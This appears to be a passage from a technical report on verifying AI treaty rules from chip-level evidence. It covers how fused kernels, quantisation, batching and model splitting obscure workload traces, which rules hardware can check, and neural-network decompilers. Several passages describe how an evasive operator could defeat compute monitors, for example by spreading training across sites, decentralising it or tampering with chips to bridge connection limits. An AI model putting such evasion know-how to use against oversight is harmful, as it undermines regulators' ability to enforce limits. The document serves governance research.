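Attention loses more structure than this block. A layer runs several attention "heads" in parallel, each with its own queries Q, keys K and values V. For N tokens and vectors of d numbers per head, each head computes

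S = QKᵀ/√d, P = softmax(S), O = PV.

S is an N × N table of scores, one for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns S into P, a table of positive weights for averaging the values, with each row adding up to 1. Two more steps often come before the averaging. Masking stops a token from drawing on later tokens, and dropout, which engineers normally use only in training, sets random entries of P to zero.

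Attention written as separate operations takes six kernels: multiply, scale, mask, softmax, dropout, multiply. Each kernel reads its input from main memory and writes its output back. With 2,048 tokens, every head has a table of about 4.2 million scores, and moving these tables takes most of the time.

As *Sim-FA* (2026) notes, softmax was the obstacle to merging these steps, because every weight depends on a sum over its whole row. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided the problem by calculating the sum in pieces. If a token's scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, and the values are v₁, v₂ and so on, its output is

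(e^s₁·v₁ + e^s₂·v₂ + …) / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …).

A kernel can load the keys and values a block at a time, keep running totals of this fraction's numerator and denominator, and divide at the end. It also tracks the largest score so far and rescales the totals to keep the exponentials from becoming too large to represent. One kernel performs all six steps, and the full table S never exists in main memory. During the backward pass, the software recomputes the scores in small tiles instead of storing them.

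Dao and colleagues measured both versions on an A100 GPU, for a forward and backward pass through attention in GPT-2 medium, a language model from 2019. Each sequence had 1,024 tokens.

| | Separate operations | Fused |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

The fused and separate versions compute the same mathematical result but leave very different traces. The fused version does about 17 arithmetic operations for each byte it moves, compared with fewer than 2 for the separate version, so a classifier trained on the ratio from one would misjudge the other by a factor of ten. A monitor searching memory for an N × N table, a fairly distinctive sign of attention, would not find one in the fused version. Dropout, which might have marked a forward pass as part of training, is also hidden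 inside the kernel.

Fused attention is now normal practice. *GatedFWA* (2025) describes FlashAttention as the default in modern language-model software.

### Kernels that developers write by hand

Dao and colleagues wrote their own kernel because compilers could not find this restructuring. The vLLM project, which develops software for running language models, describes custom kernels as faster ways to perform a model's own operations. Some of these kernels now include communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

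Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many smaller networks (the experts) and a router picks a few of them for each token. Together the experts are too large for one chip, so each GPU holds some of them. The software sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts (dispatch), runs the experts, and sends the results back to be added up (combine). If these steps ran as separate operations, a trace would show a burst of traffic, a series of matrix multiplications and another burst of traffic.

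*Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) combines communication between GPUs and expert computation in one kernel for training on NVIDIA's NVL72, a system that closely links 72 GPUs. Some small kernels first compute the router's choices and build a table of which token to fetch from where. The main kernel then divides the GPU's processors into two groups. One fetches tokens from other GPUs and later returns the results, while the other runs the experts on the tokens that have already arrived. The host computer doesn't need to intervene, so a log of kernel launches shows this work as one long kernel.

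The tokens pass through a fixed-size buffer in which new ones overwrite old ones, so a snapshot of memory would contain only the most recent tokens. Because the backward pass needs the overwritten data, its kernel replays part of the forward pass to recover it, which also blurs the boundary between forward and backward work. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, uses this software in production to train its Composer model on tens of thousands of GPUs. Sul and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the expert layers took more than half the running time of large training runs, so a kernel like this can cover a large part of the work.

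Custom kernels used to be hard to write because they require detailed knowledge of the hardware, but that is changing quickly. *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write kernels in a special language whose compiler gives detailed feedback on errors and speed. In three trials on one kernel, the agents' best versions ran a median of 14% faster than a version tuned by engineers, after a median of 1.9 hours of active work. The agents also rewrote an expert-layer kernel for Blackwell chips so that it clears the output and launches a single kernel, where the library version used for comparison launches five separate GPU activities.

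But not every team uses such kernels. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a prototype fused expert layer that its team removed in favor of a simpler design with separate steps. The prototype had spread across four layers of software before it could run a production backward pass. A verifier would find both fused and separate designs in use, and an operator's choice between them is unrelated to whether the operator obeys a rule.

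### Number formats, shared batches and split models

Three other common practices change what one chip can reveal, even when the kernels stay the same.

Quantisation stores and multiplies numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. *MpFA* (2026), for example, describes attention kernels that use 4-bit queries and keys and 8-bit values. In its 4-bit format, every 16 numbers share a scale, a factor that restores their approximate size. After quantisation, an observer can't tell from a buffer's size alone how many weights it holds. In 4-bit format, W shrinks from 33.5 million bytes to 8.4 million, plus a little for the scales, and a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix in 16-bit format also takes 8.4 million bytes. Quantisation also changes the bytes themselves, so a hash of the original weights will not match the quantised copy, although people would call both the same model.

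Low precision is some evidence of inference, because training generally needs more accurate arithmetic. Sul and colleagues contrast their training kernel, which uses 16-bit and 8-bit formats, with an inference-only kernel that multiplies 8-bit by 4-bit numbers. But *FLAMIA* (2026) presents 4-bit and 8-bit attention kernels for training, including backward kernels, so a verifier can't rely on low precision as a sign of inference for long.

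Batching combines many users' requests in one computation. When a chip generates one token for each of 64 conversations, the input matrix X has 64 rows, just as it does when the chip processes one user's 64-token prompt. In both cases, the same kernel multiplies X by the same W to compute the queries. Because no kernel boundary separates users, an observer can't tell from a chip's kernel launches how many people it is serving or what they have asked for.

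The difference remains in the attention step, where each conversation has its own history of keys and values. Even there, a list of kernel launches may not show it. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) explain in *FlashAttention-4* that software usually stores the sequence lengths in the GPU's memory, where the kernel reads them as it runs. They also note that one batch can mix prompt processing with token generation. To tell the two apart, a monitor would have to know where the lengths are stored and read them at the right moment.

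Splitting a model across chips hides its size. Suppose eight chips share the query multiplication and each holds 512 of W's 4,096 columns. Each chip then multiplies a 2,048 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 512 matrix, which takes 4.3 billion multiply-and-add operations instead of 34 billion. Engineers can also give each chip a different group of layers, or a few of the experts. In each case, one chip's trace is consistent with a much smaller model, and the missing information is in the traffic between chips and the other chips' traces. A rule that sets a threshold for the size of a model or a training run therefore can't be applied to one chip at a time.

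### One model can leave many traces

The practices above cause two problems for a verifier. One is that a single model can produce many different traces, so a signature (a recorded pattern that identifies a workload) stops working when the software changes.

Attention kernels show how fast this happens. FlashAttention-3 was written for NVIDIA's Hopper chips and used matrix instructions that don't run on Blackwell, so Zadouri and colleagues had to redesign the kernel, releasing FlashAttention-4 in March 2026. Blackwell's tensor cores are twice as fast as Hopper's, but its circuits for exponentials are no faster, so the new kernel computes 10–25% of the exponentials in softmax with ordinary multiplications and additions. A performance counter for exponentials would fall by that much with no change to the model. FlashAttention-4 also skips most of the rescaling that earlier versions performed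 for every block.

Six months later, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) changed the softmax again, replacing the running correction with a fixed shift. It also moved part of the backward pass's work into a preparatory step. Throughput rose by an average of 7.3% across 24 test cases, enough for a company with thousands of GPUs to switch.

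Settings also cause variation within a single software release. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes training software that lets engineers swap the method for sending tokens between GPUs without changing the expert computation. Sul and colleagues found that the number of tokens that should be processed at once for the highest speed ranged from 512 to 32,768, depending on the workload. Ye and colleagues' agents wrote separate kernels for different matrix sizes, with a dispatcher that picks one at each call, so a longer prompt could cause a different kernel to run.

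This problem resembles the changing layouts of Linux's data structures, and it belongs to the weak semantic gap because the information needed to solve it exists. A verifier with the operator's compiler and kernels could run a known model after each release and record the new signature. This would take a lot of work and, for in-house software, would require the operator's cooperation.

### Different computations can leave the same trace

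The other problem is that different models or tasks can produce the same trace, so no analysis of the trace can distinguish them. Training is an example, and a little calculus shows where the backward pass's two multiplications come from.

Take one token's vector x, written as a column of numbers, and let the layer compute y = Wx. (The earlier formula Q = XW placed tokens in rows. Writing them as columns transposes every matrix but changes none of the arithmetic.) Written out, each output is

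yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … .

Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to y, so that gᵢ = ∂L/∂yᵢ. Start with the gradient for x, which goes to the layer below. A small change in xⱼ moves every output yᵢ by Wᵢⱼ times that change, so the effects add up over all the outputs:

∂L/∂xⱼ = W₁ⱼg₁ + W₂ⱼg₂ + …, or ∂L/∂x = Wᵀg.

The gradient for W is simpler, because a change in Wᵢⱼ moves only the output yᵢ, by xⱼ times that change:

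∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = gᵢxⱼ, or ∂L/∂W = gxᵀ.

With 2,048 tokens, the vectors x and g become the columns of matrices X and G, and all three calculations are matrix multiplications.

| Purpose | Calculation | Sizes of the two inputs | Size of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | WX | 4,096 × 4,096 and 4,096 × 2,048 | 4,096 × 2,048 |
| Gradient for the layer below | WᵀG | 4,096 × 4,096 and 4,096 × 2,048 | 4,096 × 2,048 |
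| Gradient for the weights | GXᵀ | 4,096 × 2,048 and 2,048 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 4,096 |

Each still takes 34 billion multiply-and-add operations. Zadouri and colleagues count the multiplication and the addition separately, which gives about 69 billion operations.

WX and WᵀG have identical sizes. The transpose doesn't distinguish them, because a compiler can treat it as a different reading order for W, and an engineer may store W either way. GXᵀ has a larger output, the same size as W, but with 4,096 tokens instead of 2,048, all three products would have the same sizes. Other computations also use the sizes in the table. For example, a statistician measuring how 4,096 variables vary together across 2,048 observations computes a product with the same sizes as GXᵀ.

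So one training step takes about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations for this matrix, three times as many as inference on the same tokens, though no single kernel shows the factor of three. The weight update adds less than 0.1% to the total, even at ten operations for each of W's 16.8 million weights. A trace of the whole computation could in principle reveal the factor, and some proposals use it to distinguish training from inference by energy use. But three batches of inference also require three times as many operations as one, so the verifier must know how many tokens the chip processed to interpret the total.

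The factor of three is also only approximate:

- In fused attention, the forward kernel performs two matrix multiplications and the backward kernel five, because it recomputes the scores S before calculating four gradients. That makes training 3.5 times as costly as the forward pass.
- To save memory, engineers sometimes discard all of a layer's intermediate results and repeat its forward pass during the backward pass. This raises the factor for y = Wx to four.
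- If engineers freeze W and train other parts of the model, the chip still computes WᵀG but can skip GXᵀ, and the factor falls to two.

Matrix multiplication is also used outside neural networks, for example in k-means, an old statistical method that sorts data points into clusters by finding the nearest cluster centre to each point. The squared distance between a point x and a centre c is |x|² − 2x·c + |c|², and computing x·c for every pair of points and centres is a matrix multiplication. Ye and colleagues ran this multiplication on the tensor cores in the same 16-bit format that AI models use. With 32 sets of 65,536 points, 1,024 centres and 128 numbers per point, the multiplication is eight times as large as the query multiplication. The kernel ends by choosing the smallest distance, which someone reading its machine code could notice, but a count of matrix instructions wouldn't show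 it. The kernel also has a use inside video-generation models, so even correctly identifying it would not settle whether the chip is doing AI work.

The overlap is closest between models of the same design. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) leaves a model's layers and matrix sizes unchanged, and the model normally runs the same kernels in the same order. Only the numbers in W change. One version could be a public chatbot and the other a model that a treaty forbids. The same forward pass could also answer a customer or run a safety test, depending on where the text came from and where the answer goes. Routing in a mixture of experts depends on the data, which creates small exceptions, but you generally can't tell from the kernels and sizes which of two models with the same design is running.

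### What survives compilation

Compilers must preserve the mathematical result, which limits how much of a model's structure they can remove, so some features of the model remain in the trace.

The shapes of large matrices survive compilation, although the tiles that cover them vary. A kernel that multiplies by W must cover all 4,096 of W's columns, so the matrix's sizes appear in the kernel's parameters, its launch settings or the loops in its machine code. When the operator splits W across chips, each chip shows only the shape of its own piece.

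Some of the order of operations also survives, because layer 18 can't start on a token until layer 17 has finished with it, and the backward pass needs results from the forward pass. But a compiler can rearrange independent steps, and fusion hides the order of steps inside a kernel. Repetition is harder to hide by accident, because a model with dozens of identical layers repeats nearly the same work dozens of times per pass, and a training run repeats the whole cycle thousands of times.

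Some data movement is also unavoidable. The GPUs that Sul and colleagues used have 279 GB of main memory and a 129 MB on-chip cache, so they have to load a large model's weights from main memory during every pass. Fused attention cut memory traffic ninefold in Dao and colleagues' test, but they also proved a limit on further savings. With N tokens, vectors of d numbers and on-chip memory for M numbers, their method moves an amount of data proportional to N²d²/M. No exact attention algorithm can improve on this growth rate for every size of on-chip memory. The limit doesn't apply to approximate methods, which may be good enough for some models.

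Total arithmetic changes the least of these quantities. The same change that cut memory traffic to a ninth raised the number of operations by only 13%. New kernels for the next chip will probably alter the tiles, the exponentials and the timing again, but the multiplications by W will remain unless the operator changes the model itself. Total arithmetic is also what a cap on training compute limits. To measure it for a model that runs on thousands of chips, a verifier would have to find out which chips were working on that model and add up their totals.

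## What a treaty rule asks and which facts a chip can observe

A cap on training compute is one of the easier rules to check because it limits the amount of work chips do, which a verifier can measure. Other rules depend on the kind of work, the model involved or the intended purpose. Some of these facts leave clear evidence in the hardware and others leave none, so monitoring a chip can help much more with some rules than others.

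### Four kinds of deciding fact

Every rule has a deciding fact, which settles whether an operator has broken it. In most enacted and proposed rules, this fact is a quantity, an activity, an identity or a purpose.

Quantity rules are the most developed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications (European Commission, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The model's provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

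Activity rules allow some uses of chips and forbid others. For example, a treaty might ban large training runs but let companies keep serving their existing models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists confirming the absence of a large training run as one of three goals a verifier might have.

Identity rules concern a particular model. For example, a rule may allow an operator to deploy only a model that has passed safety tests. Baker and colleagues add the case of a state that has promised to share its best model with others. The other states would want to know that the answers they receive come from that model and not a weaker one.

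Purpose rules forbid or regulate particular uses of AI. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists practices that have been unlawful in the EU since February 2025, including social scoring and, with limited exceptions, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the technical side of the problem into three classes. In compute accounting, a chip signs measurements of its own activity, such as clock cycles. Workload classification separates AI from other computing, or one stage of a model's life from another. Detailed workload verification establishes properties of the model or its data, such as whether a training set contains material on building weapons. These classes roughly match rules about quantity, activity and identity. None matches rules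 about purpose, although checking the training data comes closest.

Real rules often combine these facts. The Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. But a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech falls outside the definition, because it can't competently perform a wide range of tasks. A verifier could estimate the number of operations from hardware, but someone would have to test the model to judge how wide a range of tasks it can perform.

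### What each record can settle

The argument below uses "trace" in the narrow sense of kernels launched, data moved, counter values and power drawn, without the contents of memory. It has four premises:

1. A trace can settle a question only if a different answer would have produced a different trace.
2. For most facts about a large model, a different answer would not change one chip's trace.
3. The combined trace of a cluster over months does depend on how much computing the cluster did and, if the monitor can find the weights, on whether they changed.
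4. Some deciding facts make no difference to any chip.

If these premises hold, hardware evidence can answer questions about quantity fairly well and questions about activity partly. It can answer questions about identity only if the verifier also has an approved copy or fingerprint for comparison, and it can't answer questions about purpose without outside evidence.

The opening premise limits what a trace can prove against an operator who is trying to defeat it. Inspectors might object that they rarely get proof and can act on strong likelihood, and evidence of likelihood is still worth collecting. O'Gara and colleagues list signs that large-scale training is likely: the number of chips, steady use near peak speed and typical patterns of communication. These signs are useful against a careless operator, but their reliability comes from observing operators who had no reason to hide. An evasive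 operator can add irrelevant computation or change the pattern.

A single chip can at most report facts about itself, such as its hours of use. Chips in a training run often do the same work on different data, so a verifier could sample one chip and multiply. But the verifier would first have to know that thousands of other chips were working on the same job, which is a fact about the cluster. The sampled chip may also never handle the training text, since O'Gara and colleagues note that only some of the chips interact with the input data when engineers split a model into stages. At the speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes for an NVIDIA H100, one chip would need about 5.6 million hours, or 640 years, to perform 10²⁵ operations.

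The trace of a single cluster can't settle a model's total training compute if the work was spread across sites. An operator can train in one data centre, copy the weights and continue in another, or use several sites at once. Scher and Thiergart think that a state trying to evade a ban would probably do this, and that a verifier may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres, such as one with 5,000 chips. The total can also keep growing for years after a model's release, because the Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run and to include all later development by the same provider. Settling the total therefore requires traces from every site that worked on the model, and somebody has to follow the weights from one site to the next.

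The contents of memory can sometimes reveal a user's purpose, which challenges the premise that some facts make no difference to any chip. A monitor that could read memory would find users' questions and the model's answers, and it might well recognise a request for help with a weapon. Even so, the same explanation of how a toxin works could go to a medical student or a poisoner. Some rules also depend on intentions that never reach a chip. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the key criterion for a "high-risk" system in the EU is the purpose that the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), a system can be high-risk without anyone having used it, so its sales materials can determine its classification before any customer's request reaches a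 chip.

| Deciding fact | Example | One chip's trace | Joint trace of all clusters over months | Facts needed from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | No more than 10²⁵ operations for one model | Only that chip's share | Total work, or an upper limit on it | Which work the rule counts towards the model |
| Activity | No large training runs | Weak signs | Repeated weight updates, if the monitor can find the weights | What the operator did later with generated text |
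| Identity | Only the tested model may run | The model's shapes at most | Shapes and size | A copy or fingerprint of the approved weights |
| Purpose | No emotion recognition at work | Nothing decisive | Nothing decisive | Who uses the output, and what for |

### How the Commission counts a training run

Quantity rules need a way of counting, and the Commission accepts two. One starts from the hardware:

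C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the chip's peak operations per second and U the average utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 hours of H100 time. At 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

The other method starts from the model. For many large language models, it gives

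C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (mostly weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the two operations per weight and token in a forward pass, times the factor of three for a full training step.

A verifier could get the number of chips (N) and the length of the training run (L) by watching the chips. Peak performance per chip (H) is harder to determine because it depends on the number format. Chips generally run faster in lower precision, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. To get average utilization (U), the verifier would need a trustworthy counter or would have to guess. The number of parameters (P) and the number of training tokens (D) come from the operator's own records.

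Neither formula specifies which computing to include. For systemic-risk models, the Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission also gives examples of what to include and exclude, and most of these classifications depend on facts that no chip records.

| Work done on the chips | Does it count? | What a verifier must find out |
|---|---|---|
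| Passes that directly update the weights | Yes | Whether the weights changed |
| Generating private training text, including text that is thrown away | Yes | How the operator used the text later |
| Generating training text that is publicly accessible | No | Whether the text is public |
| Training other weights that the provider merges into the model | Yes | Whether a merger followed |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No | Why the operator ran the model |
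| Experiments that help only through lessons that people learn | No | What happened to the results |
| Training a parent model, whose behaviour the new model learns to copy (distillation) | No | How the two models are related |
| Repeating forward work to save memory | No | Whether the chip did the same work twice |

Repeated forward work is the only excluded item that a detailed trace could reveal without the operator's help. It makes the two methods give different totals, because it raises the computation in a training step from the equivalent of three forward passes to about four, while the formula still counts three. If 6 × P × D comes to 9 × 10²⁴ for a training run, the chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The run would be below the EU threshold by the formula but above it by an uncorrected hardware count.

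The Commission also allows an overall error of 30% of the reported estimate, because providers often have to make it before training is complete. An honest report of 8 × 10²⁴ could therefore describe a run that used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵. A treaty with the same tolerance would gain little from a meter accurate to 1%, at least near the threshold.

### Hard cases for "training"

Rules about training work best when a company collects text, trains one model from start to finish and then serves it, but much current practice is more complicated.

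Companies often train models on text that other models have generated. Suppose a model with 500 billion weights, all of them used for every token, writes 10 trillion tokens. At two operations per weight per token, this takes about 10²⁵ operations, all of them inference. The company keeps the best tenth and uses it to train a new model with 100 billion weights, which takes 6 × 10²³ operations. Under the Commission's rule, the new model's total is about 1.06 × 10²⁵ operations, since the discarded text counts too. The weight updates account for only 6% of it. If the company had put all the generated text on a public website, the total on a plain reading would be 6 × 10²³, about 18 times lower, even though the chips did the same work.

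Months after its chips generate the text, a company can still choose whether to train on it, so the fact the rule depends on may not exist when the chips run. A complete record of every cluster would help only if a verifier could use it to trace the text from the machines that generated it to the machines that trained on it.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, the software scores its attempts, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats many times. A company might use 900 chips to generate attempts and 100 to update the weights. Each of the 900 chips would only run inference and would look much like a chip serving a chatbot. The joint trace of all 1,000 chips would differ because the updating chips send new weights to the generating chips after every round, perhaps every few minutes, whereas a chatbot might receive new weights every few weeks.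 The joint trace can therefore reveal this kind of training in principle, although an operator could blur this pattern by updating less often or by sending only small changes to the weights.

The operations are also awkward to count. Attempts that help to improve the model count under the Commission's general rule. The Commission excludes the computing used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores attempts, but doesn't mention the forward passes that the reward model makes while scoring. These passes contribute to the final model's capabilities, so they should probably count, though a company could argue otherwise.

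Small adapters raise a different problem. An engineer can freeze W and train two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes

y = Wx + B(Ax).

If A is 16 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 16, they hold 131,072 numbers together, compared with 16.8 million in W. A monitor that only checks whether the chip overwrites W would miss the adapter's training. To catch it, the monitor also has to detect repeated writes to small regions of memory, which are common in ordinary inference. A fingerprint of W would still match the approved model even though the adapter might have removed the model's safety training, so an identity check has to cover every number that affects the output.

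Training an adapter also takes very little compute. For a frozen model of 100 billion weights and a billion tokens of text, the forward and backward passes take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 8,000 times the compute this adapter needs. The EU set the threshold that high to spare most developers who adapt models. A treaty meant to keep a dangerous ability out of a model would need a different threshold.

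Some scientific simulations use the same matrix multiplications as AI models without training anything, so a count of matrix operations includes work the rule doesn't cover. Other scientific programs do train neural networks. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to predict weather, which is not general-purpose if weather is all it can do competently. The trace would correctly show a training run, but the model would fall outside the rule because its abilities are narrow.

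The last hard case is a model that does both a permitted task and a forbidden one. A company might run the same face-analysis model on customers in its shop and on employees in its offices. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work covers only the offices, though other rules may apply to the shop. The weights and kernels are the same in both places, and the images could look very similar. Whether the ban applies depends on the relationship between the person in the picture and the company, which an inspector could discover from a contract or a site visit.

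### Vague rules and missing evidence

These cases are hard for two reasons. We can separate them by imagining an observer with complete information, including every number on every chip, every email and every contract. If even this observer can't decide whether the operator has broken the rule, the rule is vague. If the observer can decide but a monitor on the chips can't, the trace is missing information.

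For the face-analysis model and most generated training text, the observer only lacks information. Once an observer knows who the people in the pictures are, or whether the text is public and where it went, the answer follows. Better sensors might help with the generated text by tracking data between clusters. They won't show whether the people in the pictures are employees, so the verifier needs documents or witnesses for that.

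Whether a reward model's forward passes count is unclear mostly because the rule is vague. People could agree on exactly what the chips did and still disagree on whether it counts. The exclusion of experiments that help only through lessons learnt by people is also vague, since it isn't clear whether it applies when an AI system draws the lesson and uses it on its own successor. Only the people who write or interpret the rule can fix this. The Commission has made a start with its list of examples, which it says may change as technology evolves. But its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

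Adapters involve both problems. If an operator keeps an adapter secret, information is missing. But even with full knowledge, people could disagree about whether the frozen model plus the adapter is "the approved model". The Commission avoids this question for a provider's own changes by treating every later version as the same model. That definition is sensible for a duty to keep assessing risks, but it would be a poor one for a rule requiring a new test before each changed version is released, because no version would ever count as new.

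Vagueness also makes verification harder in practice. When a monitor reports something suspicious, an operator can reply that the monitor is wrong or that the rule doesn't cover the activity. Clear definitions make it harder to dispute what the rule covers. Engineers also need them, because they can't build a test for "training" until somebody has chosen between, say, "any change to the weights" and "any computing that improves the model".

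### Rules written in hardware terms

A treaty could avoid many of these difficulties by regulating something that hardware can measure directly, such as chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of compute accounting in which a data centre keeps a register of its activities, the verifier checks the entries, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

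Suppose a site has 10,000 H100 chips. At the peak rate used above, they could perform at most 2.56 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. The site couldn't complete a 10²⁶-operation run in that time, even if a lower-precision format doubled the chips' speed. A verifier could establish this by counting chips, without examining any kernels. A 10²⁵-operation run would need only 39% of the site's capacity, so to rule one out, the verifier would have to account for at least 61% of the chips' potential work. Unexplained work can also build up over time, and if 10% of capacity stays unexplained every month, the total could reach 10²⁵ operations after four months. The method works best for high thresholds and short periods, and it depends on the verifier knowing about all the chips.

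Another option is to limit how chips connect. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because it would probably need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In one, each chip communicates at high speed only with others in a fixed group. In the other, chips check each other's cryptographic identities, and a regulator can raise or lower the number that may connect.

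A rough calculation shows why this separates inference from large training runs. If each of the 128 chips produces 1,000 tokens a second and each token takes four bytes, the group sends out about half a megabyte per second. Suppose the limit is ten megabytes per second, to leave some room. Training a model with 100 billion weights across many groups normally means exchanging about 200 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients at every step. At the limit, one exchange would take 5.6 hours, and 10,000 steps would take more than six years.

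The waiting time depends on the training method. If groups of chips exchanged gradients only every 100 steps and compressed them a hundredfold, the wait over 10,000 steps would fall to less than six hours. Researchers are working on this kind of decentralised training, which O'Gara and colleagues expect could weaken limits on cluster size. They also describe cheaper ways round a limit, such as sending data through the host computer or tampering with a few chips and using them as a bridge between groups.

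A connection limit also allows a good deal that a rule about training was meant to cover. A group of 128 H100s running for 90 days at 50% utilisation can perform about 4.9 × 10²³ operations on its own. That is about a twentieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but far more than training an adapter requires. The group can also generate training text for another cluster, because text passes easily through a slow link. The limit would hinder legitimate work, including simulations that need many connected chips and inference with models too large for one group. Replacing broken chips would also be awkward if a group's membership is fixed.

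The threshold on training compute stands in for a rule that is closer to what people want but harder to check, and each further step towards hardware widens that gap. Scher and Thiergart write that an ideal agreement might allow dangerous AI development only after international approval of a safety case, an argued demonstration that a system is safe. They use the amount of pre-training compute instead because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss how to verify the ideal rule. They also expect that agreements may later have to cover inference and post-training. Baker and colleagues note more generally that even if a verifier confirmed that a model was trained with fewer than a given number of operations, somebody would still have to show that the number addresses the danger.

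The AI Act has a partial remedy for this. The Act only presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the most advanced capabilities, and the provider can present evidence against this but bears the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds and adjust the thresholds. A treaty could similarly use a hardware measurement to trigger closer examination by people. This works well for models that the measurement flags by mistake, but less well for models it misses, because somebody has to notice them first.

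Rules about a model's purpose are harder to redraft. Baker and colleagues suggest restating some of them as rules about data. A limit on military AI could become a limit on training with weapons data, and a rule against harmful uses could become a requirement to filter certain requests and answers. A verifier could check both against declared data, but a military model for a narrow task may need too little computing to reach any scale the treaty monitors. The same problem limits rules on training data. Baker and colleagues consider a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data within the scope of their methods, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because an operator could break the stricter rule with little computing.

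## Reading a model's structure back from kernels and counters

Researchers can recover more than total arithmetic from what a chip executes. When nobody was trying to mislead them, they have rebuilt a working copy of a model from its compiled program. Those results come from fairly small networks on ordinary processors, and the published methods recover much less on GPUs. The methods below assume that software behaves as documented, so they address the weak semantic gap.

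### Decompilers for compiled networks

A decompiler translates machine code back into something closer to what people wrote. Ordinary decompilers produce C code, which a reader must still study to find out that a function is one layer of a neural network. In 2022 two teams published decompilers that output the network itself. DnD, presented at the USENIX Security conference, handles programs for several types of processor. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) presented BTD, which handles only programs for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers.

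BTD takes a standalone program that a deep-learning compiler has produced from an image-recognition model. It works in three steps:

1. A classifier trained on labelled machine code names the operation that each function performs, such as ReLU or convolution (which slides a small grid of weights over an image). This is possible because the compiler usually turns each operation, or each fused group, into one function.
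2. BTD runs the program and records which function's output feeds which other function. This gives the order of the layers.
3. For operations that have weights, BTD works through the recorded instructions with symbols in place of numbers, a technique called symbolic execution.

Suppose the program contains the layer y = Wx from the earlier example. Symbolic execution of the code for one output would give a formula such as y₁ = W₁₁x₁ + W₁₂x₂ + …, with 4,096 terms. The number of terms is the number of columns in W, and the addresses from which the code loaded the W values show where the weights are and how the compiler arranged them. Another compiler might group the additions differently, but the sum would be the same. BTD relies on this consistency. Liu and colleagues argue that each operation has a strict mathematical definition, so its meaning stays the same even when its machine code looks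 completely different.

The team tested BTD on 65 programs compiled with eight versions of three compilers. The programs contained nearly 3 million instructions, and BTD processed them in 60 hours. From VGG, a large image-recognition network, BTD recovered more than 100 million weights. The error rate was under 0.1% for the program compiled with TVM and zero for the one compiled with Glow. The researchers rebuilt the models in PyTorch and compiled them again, and almost all the new programs behaved identically to the originals.

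The second step works with any valid input, even a meaningless image, because these networks perform the same operations whatever the image shows. A mixture of experts would be harder, since one input may use only some of the experts.

### What breaks when the compiler changes

Liu and colleagues compared four compiled versions of the first convolution in VGG16: one from Glow, two from TVM (with and without optimisation), and one from NNFusion. Glow's code had many interconnected branches. TVM's code was more compact with optimisation than without. NNFusion's code did little more than call a ready-made library routine. Such calls are easy to decompile because the routine reveals the operation.

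BTD handled this variety by training a separate classifier for each compiler version, so the user must know the version in advance. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, found that about 57.9% of BTD's training data for TVM, and 18.3% for Glow, also appeared in its test data. The classifiers they retrained without the overlap had poor accuracy on other compiler versions, and even within a version made too many errors for direct use. So the first step in BTD's method was probably less reliable than the original results suggested. Li and colleagues also criticise DnD because it relies so heavily on symbolic execution that it can handle only models of limited size, and because it doesn't deal well with optimised code.

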